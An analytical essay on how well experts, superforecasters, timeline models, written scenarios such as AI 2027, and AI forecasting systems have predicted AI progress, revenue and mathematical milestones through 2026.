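The benchmark has also changed since the panel made its forecasts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% before the update, so corrections may account for part of the rise to 94%. They can't explain why the 2025 forecast was too low, because models exceeded it on the original problems.

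The experts' 2030 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, came true almost as soon as they made it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the survey closed on December 20, 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. Todd gives a figure of 53% by the end of 2025. Both are far above the 14% that the median expert expected for 2026.

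But this test is very small. A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's report that the test had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. With 15 problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The question also resolves to the highest score so far, even if later models do worse on new problems, so luck can only raise the outcome.

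The forecasts of time horizons were closer. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, panelists predicted the longest tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best horizon so far was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Todd writes that AI had already reached the forecast level in April, but this is true only of the public's median, and only if one uses the rounded figures and the model's own date.

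The experts' forecast is almost exactly what METR's old trend implied. A horizon of 1.5 hours in April that doubles every seven months reaches about 3.4 hours by the end of December. With the doubling time of 131 days that METR had published in January for models since 2023, it would reach about 5.8 hours, close to Todd's own forecast of 6. (METR's rates are for the 50% horizon, so this assumes that the 80% horizon grows equally fast.)

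The panel expected growth to slow in later years. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. Even the seven-month trend would reach eight hours sooner, in September 2027.

### Forecasts of mathematical discoveries

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences answered a survey about future milestones. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

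AI reached this milestone in 2026, about 28 years before the researchers' median date. Todd reports that OpenAI's AI solved one of the remaining six, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

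The expert panel expected earlier success, but on an easier question, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. The median probabilities were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

The figures for 2027 and 2030 are close to a projection from the human record alone. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year. If that rate continued and AI helped with every solution, the chance of at least one would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. Many of the panelists with low forecasts mentioned the slow historical rate. Projecting from that rate assumes that conditions stay the same, but they changed.

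A single event that experts gave a 10% chance is only weak evidence of poor calibration. The 10% also combines several kinds of doubt. Some panelists thought the question would resolve only when the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded a prize, which can't happen until at least two years after publication. They could have expected a proof in 2026 and still given a probability near zero for 2027. Todd notes that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes result could take several years.

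Others doubted AI's abilities, including a mathematician on the panel who wrote that AI's new results so far would be "very easy for top working mathematicians". Panelists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and that the result would come within a year or a year and a half. Panelists with low forecasts mostly ignored such statements or dismissed them as corporate publicity. OpenAI produced the first solution about 20 months after Hassabis spoke.

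### Revenue, risk and public concern

The AI Digest respondents forecast test scores well but were less accurate about AI's effects. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue (roughly the latest month's sales times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did, up from about 0.4%. A forecast of no change would have been much closer than the median on public concern, but worse on revenue.

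Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting point. AI Digest gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the later figure gives $19.2 billion, but revenue rose about 4.8-fold.

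Forecasters underestimated revenue again the next year. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast for leading AI companies was $225 billion, which may turn out to be too high.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models.

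| Risk | Change in question | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | yes |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes |

The Brier score for the three questions that resolved is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Three questions are too few to conclude much. Respondents did worst on biological and similar risks, mainly because they didn't expect models to give useful help to people with little training.

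Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, that forecasters who insist on clear yes-or-no answers end up with very narrow questions. He would prefer to test whole worldviews. People with different views of AI would each say what they expect for a range of indicators, and others would judge which view fits best. Narayanan also co-wrote the expert panel's white paper.

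The AI Digest results partly support this criticism. Someone who had looked only at the benchmark questions would have overestimated how well the respondents understood AI's effects. But the questions about revenue and public concern also had clear answers, so organizers can ask clear questions about society if somebody collects the data. Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on those two topics partly because they had less high-quality data to extrapolate from.

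Relying on human judgment to score forecasts also creates problems. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes how the prediction seemed clearly wrong after a series of AI proofs, but was more ambiguous on a closer look. If a forecaster can't easily tell whether their own prediction failed, people with opposing worldviews will probably find it harder to agree on whose predictions failed.

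In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere makes the related complaint that forecasting questions about AI rarely bear on a decision. Questions about the number of AI papers or the price of graphics chips add to a general picture of the field, but few people would act differently because of the answers. Sempere points to one remedy for vague concepts, which is to ask several overlapping questions and combine them into an index. For example, an index of AI's usefulness could combine revenue, hours of use and customers' renewal rates. The index would cover more than any single measure and still resolve by a fixed rule, though someone would have to choose the weights.

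### Why forecasts of progress were too low

Forecasters in 2025 had to decide whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. The expert panel seems to have made the same mistake to a greater degree, since its forecast of time horizons matches the old trend.

Todd also notes that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who adds a fixed number of points each year will underestimate gains while scores are still low. On FrontierMath, some panelists expected gains to get larger as scores approached 50%, while others thought the fastest progress was already over.

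Many of the written explanations contain specific doubts about the technology. Panelists with low forecasts thought that language models only recombine patterns, that developers would run out of good mathematical data, or that companies had little reason to work on mathematics. Todd had expected a large gap between solving problems with known answers and discovering something new. On Cybench, some AI Digest respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny, so their forecasts reflected expected disclosure as well as ability.

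Starting figures also go out of date quickly. Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 29% on FrontierMath in August 2025, soon after panelists had seen a best score of 19%. The panel's background information gave 2% as the share of US work hours that involve generative AI, but a later version of the same study estimated between 1.6% and 6.6%. Todd reports that most forecasters expected about 4% by the end of 2025 and that the result was 5.7%. Because the range for the starting figure is so wide, the difference is weak evidence that forecasters underestimated adoption.

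Sempere suggests a more general cause, which is that good short-term forecasters learn to predict little change. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, someone who always forecasts 0% will have a perfect record and score slightly better than someone who correctly forecasts 2%. If it happens in year 50, the correct forecaster finally moves ahead, but only just, with a total squared error of 0.98 against 1.00. Tournaments that run for a few years will therefore often select the wrong person.

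This fits the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave the AI results lower probabilities than experts did. It doesn't fit the 2026 survey as well, since superforecasters expected eight-hour time horizons to arrive two years sooner than experts did. The superforecasters may have learned from the earlier errors.

All of these explanations came after the results, and most rely on what forecasters wrote or remembered. Only a few dozen of the 421 AI Digest respondents explained their answers. Todd's claim that almost everyone forecast too low has exceptions. The AI Digest median was too high for SWE-bench Verified. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario AI 2027, a figure later revised to about 75%.

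### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, but people with a good short-run record might also be more believable about the long run. The 2022 tournament was partly a test of this idea. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero.

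The AI Digest survey had a similar result. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. One reason is that people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about their importance. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close human-level machines are.

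These are weak tests of whether people who forecast AI accurately tend to hold a particular long-run view, because most of the questions in the 2022 tournament were about other subjects. On the four AI results, experts' forecasts were closer than superforecasters'. Experts also gave a higher chance (9% compared with 1%) that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. That question will resolve in 2030, along with others that can show whether the same people are accurate over eight years.

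The expert panel may eventually provide a better test, because its members differ so much. Disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. On the question about a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of experts gave a probability below about 30% and another quarter gave one above about 81%. The institute plans to find out which experts were most accurate and what those experts believe about other questions.

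Panelists have already raised their long-run forecasts of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose by only 0.07.

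The first version of the white paper misdescribed one of the panel's most widely noticed long-run results. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the blogger titotal showed that the experts had estimated what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid.

The two can have quite different answers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, 90% of the panel will call it rapid, and if it doesn't, 20% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. The expert should then answer

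0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

This is the best answer under the panel's scoring rule, which penalizes the squared error. Under a rule that penalized the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because that is the more likely of the two outcomes. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. Nobody knows how many panelists answered which question, so the 23% is hard to interpret.

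A commenter on titotal's post also pointed out that the "slow" scenario, the lowest of the three options, already included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected less progress had no suitable option, and the description may have led panelists to see that much progress as the minimum.

The institute corrected the text. Its researchers defended asking about the panel's future opinion because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, but the panelists' opinions can be counted. They also said that none of the report's main findings depended on this question. That seems right for the forecasts of FrontierMath and the other benchmarks, which are judged by published scores. titotal recommends asking people directly what they believe and adding a separate question that can be scored.

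The panel still uses the method for AGI. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do. Both figures are about agreement among panelists, which could come before AGI arrives or some years after.

### A comparison with a million other questions

People forecast many other things well. *The knowability of the future*, a 2026 study of about a million resolved questions, found that the collective forecasts were well calibrated overall. The questions covered twelve fields and periods from hours to years. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that they came from three prediction markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, and the forecasting platform Metaculus.

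Forecasters can be well calibrated over a million questions and still make large errors about AI. Suppose they give a 10% chance to each of 100,000 events, 1,000 of them about AI progress. If half of the AI events and 10% of the others happen, the overall rate is 10.4%, so the forecasts still look almost perfectly calibrated.

Blizovsky (2026), in *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב*, reports that the study's forecasters systematically overestimated the probability of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated it in elections. The error on technology is the opposite of the error on AI benchmarks. Both findings may be right, because questions about technology often ask whether a company will release a product by a certain date, and companies are often late. On a benchmark question, any company in the world can produce the result, so a delay at one of them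 matters much less.

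## Timeline models and written scenarios

A timeline model derives a date for human-level AI in explicit steps, whereas a panelist can give a date without explaining it. Anyone can change a step in the model and see how far the date moves. A written scenario describes what happens along the way, often month by month. Both make near-term predictions that people can already check, but their most important predictions are about a period nobody has data on.

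### How a timeline model works

The modeler chooses a measurable quantity, decides what value would correspond to a milestone, and projects when the quantity will reach that value. Many models then add a feedback loop, since AI that helps with AI research should make the quantity grow faster.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used biology to estimate how much compute it would take, with the algorithms of the time, to train an AI that could transform the economy. A brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second and a person reaches 30 after about 10^9 seconds, so a person's learning takes about 10^24 operations. Repeating the evolution of the brain would take about 10^41. Cotra divided the probability among these two anchors and several in between, then projected computing prices, budgets and improvements in algorithms to get a median date of around 2050. Two years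 later Cotra moved it to about 2040. Developers have since passed the lowest anchor without transforming the economy. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, includes AI speeding up its own development, which Cotra's model left out. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model tracks effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The original version used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In the model, as AI takes over coding and then the choice of experiments, algorithms improve faster, which makes effective compute grow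 faster. This feedback is small at first. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms, so if AI makes work on them 50% faster, total progress speeds up by about 25%.

### Several curves through the same points

The predicted date depends heavily on how the modeler continues the trend. Suppose researchers measure AI's time horizon five times in two years. One modeler assumes it doubles every six months. Another assumes the first doubling took seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

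| Month | Measured horizon (minutes) | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 57 | 60 | 54 |
| 12 | 112 | 120 | 104 |
| 18 | 226 | 240 | 213 |
| 24 | 480 | 480 | 480 |

These made-up data can't distinguish the two curves, because neither misses a measurement by more than about 7%. Their forecasts are very different.

| Horizon | Constant: months from now | Shrinking: months from now |
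|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 26 | 17 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 48 | 26 |
| 100 years of work | 88 | 36 |
| Unlimited | never | 46 |

The horizon on the second curve becomes infinite before the horizon on the first reaches one year of work. Another year of data might not be enough to tell which curve is right, because the curves would then give horizons of 32 and 59 hours, a difference within METR's usual margin of error for a single model.

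One parameter in the AI Futures Model sets how quickly the doubling times shrink. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR warns that changing this parameter can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to set it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports nearly the same range and offers an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33. Extra parameters let a model represent more of the process, but they can also fit noise in the data. The simpler model avoids the time horizon problem, though its forecast of about 2032 depends on its own assumptions.

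In June 2025, titotal criticized the earlier model behind *AI 2027* for the same weakness. In one version, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, so the time to an infinite horizon was ten times the length of the next doubling. In the example above, the next doubling takes 4.6 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in 46 months whether it starts at eight hours or eight seconds. titotal also showed that a curve the team had shared publicly did not come from its model. Eli Lifland, one of the modelers, accepted several of the criticisms but defended the shrinking doubling times. One argument for them, which METR also considers good, is that an AI able to do everything people can do would have no finite horizon, so growth must speed up at some point. The argument leaves open when the speed-up starts and how strong it is.

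The threshold is also uncertain. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. He cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one. If the doubling time stayed at four months, the lower threshold alone would bring the date forward by about six months. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

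### Coding uplift and revenue

Because of these problems, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the threshold. One is revenue. The other is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In a simplified version, uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = d × log2((U* − 1)/(U − 1))

U is the uplift today, U* is the uplift at the milestone, and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo estimates that U is 2, U* is 20 and d is 5 months, which puts the milestone about 21 months away. Raising U* to 32, the value in the full model, adds less than four months. The current uplift matters much more. If U is 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026, the milestone is 13 months away. If U is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, it is 44 months away.

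The doubling time comes largely from the same kind of survey. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would imply a doubling time of about two months. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time, partly to allow for other researchers' views.

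The time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This is weak confirmation, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. The project acknowledges that these people may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, and Lifland saw results from the simplified uplift model before setting the uplift inputs. People using the same framework can also disagree widely. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to the *AI 2027* timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the project's own forecasters did.

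The modelers also adjust the results using their own judgment. Lifland's earlier model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland forecast 2030 to allow for unknown errors and now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

The forecasts now assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. Until this update, the project's documents implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention, but some forecasters assumed there would be none. If a government slows AI development, nobody will be able to score the new forecasts directly, and the old ones will be hard to score because their assumptions were unclear.

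### How AI 2027 was graded

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, until AI surpasses people at all tasks during 2027. The writers repeatedly asked what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). Every added detail makes the whole scenario less likely, so grading the details separately makes more sense than asking whether the scenario came true.

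In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed the scenario's numerical predictions by calculating a pace for each one. If the scenario reaches some value after six months and it actually takes nine, the pace is 6/9, or 67%. Their overall estimate, about 65%, came from averaging categories of predictions. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered these worse indicators. New data raised the overall estimate to about 75% in July, so the choice of average mattered at least as much as the new data.

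A later AI Futures Project update put the pace at 70–90%. It left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which may explain part of the apparent improvement. One of those predictions had missed badly. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

The scenario did better on three benchmarks that AI Digest's survey also covered. Its forecasts were for early 2026, a few months later than the survey's.

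| Benchmark | Survey median, end of 2025 | AI 2027, early 2026 | Best result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 60% | 80% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% | 85% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.13 |

The scenario was closer on the first two, and the survey was closer on the third. The scenario's writers had seen a few more months of progress than most of the survey's respondents.

Some grades depend on which version of the forecast is used. By February 2026, the time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the team's central model, but 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve that titotal had criticized. Research uplift had the lowest grade, 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained in comments at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. Their estimates rose about as fast as they had expected but were lower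 throughout. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so the forecasters were grading one of their own estimates against another.

A pace below 100% can still be as fast as the forecasters expected. The AI Futures Project explains on its *AI 2027* website that 2027 was the most likely single year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but Lifland's median was 2030, which would correspond to a steady pace of around 40%.

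These grades cover the easier part of the forecast. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends. After that, AI speeds up its own development so much that the writers thought events could plausibly go five times faster or slower. Someone who expected the same trends in 2025 and 2026 but no such acceleration would have earned the same grades. Lifland expects evidence that distinguishes the two views to appear before very advanced AI does, although that evidence will need careful interpretation.

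### Revenue in September 2026

According to Todd, *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reached that figure by the end of July. OpenAI was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, according to FutureSearch's *OpenAI annualized run rate revenue mid 2027*. Both companies exceeded the forecast, although they count sales through partners differently.

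A chart in the scenario puts OpenBrain's revenue for the whole of 2026 at $35 billion, but the AI Futures Project's accompanying *Compute Forecast* puts the leading company's at $45 billion. The second forecast starts from OpenAI's revenue of about $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024, and assumes that growth will slow.

A simpler forecast would have assumed that revenue keeps quadrupling every year. That gives a yearly rate of about $66 billion at the end of July 2026, almost exactly Anthropic's figure, and about $84 billion at the end of September, far above OpenAI's. The simpler forecast was therefore more accurate than the scenario if "the leading company" means whichever one is ahead, but less accurate if it means OpenAI, whose revenue both were based on. A forecaster could have avoided this ambiguity by naming the company and the accounting method in advance.

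### Credit for partial matches

The scenario's descriptions are harder to grade than its numbers. It predicted that coding agents would act more like employees in 2025, "taking instructions via Slack or Teams". Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this right in spirit because people gave agents more independence, although use through Slack or Teams wasn't especially common. A stricter grader could count this as two predictions, one right and one wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo also recorded clear misses. The scenario has China nationalizing its AI research in mid-2026, and they see no sign that this has happened.

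Checking even a numerical prediction sometimes takes judgment. *AI 2027* forecast a score of 65% on OSWorld for mid-2025, but researchers then replaced the test with a corrected version. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that one model's score rose from 28% to 36% on the new version and another's fell from 38% to 31%. It concludes that the versions are similar enough to compare, and gives a score of 62% for September 2025. That is close to the forecast, but the three-point gap is smaller than the eight- and seven-point changes between versions.

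The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. The success rate is 48% if partial matches count for nothing, 57% if they count for half, and 67% if they count in full. None of these figures measures skill without an estimate of how likely the predictions were, because getting half of them right is impressive if each had a 10% chance but poor if each had a 90% chance.

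One remedy is to turn a scenario into separate questions before the outcomes are known. Manifold's prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* does this and leaves out claims that nobody could resolve accurately. Traders gave a 70% chance to revenue of $45 billion and a 9% chance to China nationalizing AI research. A grader could give more credit for a correct prediction that traders had considered unlikely. Some questions are still vague, such as whether AI can do "everything taught by a CS degree".

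### What 2026 looks like

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster comes partly from "What 2026 looks like", a scenario published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The AI Futures Project credits it with predicting models that reason step by step, gains from letting them compute for longer, US controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the scenario a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

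The scenario also contained errors. AI propaganda has been less effective than Kokotajlo feared. The scenario has AI matching expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at a high level in 2022. A grader who asked only whether AI learned to play Diplomacy would count this prediction as a success, even though the date was off by about three years.

The 2021 scenario is impressive because a forecast of no change would have missed nearly all of these developments. But people looked back at it because it had done well, and they have probably forgotten many less accurate scenarios from 2021. *AI 2027* is a better test in this respect because it became famous before anyone could check most of its predictions.

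### Reasoning from task difficulty

Extending a trend gives little information about tasks that AI can't do at all. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works well for tasks where AI already has some minimal skill. For other tasks, Erdil recommends asking how hard they are in principle, given how much computing power the brain uses, what training data is available, and how difficult it is to check results.

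Erdil gives several examples of forecasters who went wrong by assuming that future AI would resemble the AI of their time. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that computers would be best at tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules. Machine learning then produced systems that do many tasks even though no one understands their internal calculations. A 2016 list of what AI could and couldn't do included neither programming nor mathematics.

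Erdil's reasoning about human-level AI partly follows Cotra's. Developers already have enough computing power to match the brain, so they mainly lack a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most about 10^45 operations. People have used perhaps 10^30 so far, and may use 1,000 times as many by 2030. If the algorithm is equally likely to appear at each of the fifteen tenfold increases from 10^30 to 10^45, the chance of finding it by 2030 is three in fifteen, or 20%. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for uncertainty about the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

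This method has a weakness similar to that of the fitted curves, because no data support the assumption that each tenfold increase is equally likely to succeed. If the upper limit were 10^40 instead of 10^45, the chance would be 30%. Erdil's reasoning about the order in which AI will master different tasks is more convincing. He expected scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than many people thought, because evolution has given people especially efficient algorithms for seeing and moving but not for scientific reasoning. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this prediction, although AI was already improving quickly at mathematics when he made it.

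### Planning without a single date

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments could similarly prepare for AGI arriving soon if they consider it plausible and serious enough. The exact date then matters less, but the probability still matters because a government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on each scenario.

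The Centre for Future Generations, a European policy organization, built scenarios for planning rather than prediction. Its researchers chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI makes AI research at least three times as fast. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, they discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. They left out futures with powerful, freely available models and no large-scale misuse because futures with misuse seemed more useful for planning, not because the others seemed unlikely. The share of scenarios in which something goes wrong is therefore not an estimate of how likely that is.

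Sarma and colleagues also advise governments to choose in advance which observations would make them revise their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects without human help, or automating more than half of AI research. They would tie each policy to the relevant evidence, so that safety rules respond to new capabilities and help for workers responds to changes in jobs and productivity. This works only if somebody can measure the chosen observations in time. METR's set of tasks contained few longer than eight hours in early 2026, so a government that wanted to act on the first example would have to pay for much longer tests before AI could pass them.

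## Forecasts made by AI systems

A government that plans for several scenarios has to update its forecasts often, and paying people to do this is expensive. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to produce a forecast, as the blogger Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). AI systems can produce one much faster, and on short-range questions the best of them are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. There is far less evidence that they can forecast AI's own progress and effects.

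### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that leads it through a long research process, as Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the system built by the company Cassi AI. The system splits a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and keeps only recent and relevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

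The forecasting platform Metaculus runs simple bots that answer questions such as whether a company will file to go public within two months. Each bot searches the news, then prompts a model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Each bot does this five times and combines the answers. If the five estimates are 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 30%, the median is 7%, but the 30% estimate raises the average to about 11%.

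Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots also adjust the combined forecast. If events that a bot gave a 7% chance have happened only 4% of the time, the bot can lower its 7% forecasts to 4%. Most winners also set a minimum and a maximum probability, so that one overconfident mistake can't ruin their score. Winners used about 1.7 separate research sources on average, and other bots used one. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model, but only if that model is among the best.

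*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives examples of this research. An agent from Preseen, a forecasting company that de Neufville works with, read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents to answer one question and followed Vatican newsletters to answer another. De Neufville used to think AI lacked the judgment to compete with skilled people. He now thinks people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take them too long, and that AI has less need of such shortcuts. AI agents still fail to read some web pages and are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

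### ForecastBench and the human baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests AI systems on questions about future events. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A computer generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. The benchmark adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions and converts them to a scale. According to Epoch AI, a score of 100 on this scale is perfect and 50 is equivalent to an uninformed guess.

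*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. It noted that the statistician Nate Silver had predicted AI would catch up in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen in one to two. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the best one, Cassi's, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data gave little reason to think that either side was better. The Forecasting Research Institute called this probable parity and said the results didn't establish that AI was ahead.

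Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. People and current AI systems have therefore answered different questions, and comparing them depends on a statistical adjustment that the institute itself says grows less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone, although they normally do better in teams, and hardly updated their forecasts. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company adds that the benchmark tests many AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the human score by luck.

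These are good reasons not to conclude that AI would beat a team of superforecasters working today. They explain AI's progress since October less well, because the institute was already using the same human forecasts then. But the statistical adjustment has since become less reliable, so the size of that progress is uncertain. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 entries, calculates the score someone would get by submitting the displayed price unchanged. The table shows scores on market questions in August 2026.

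| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The displayed price, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

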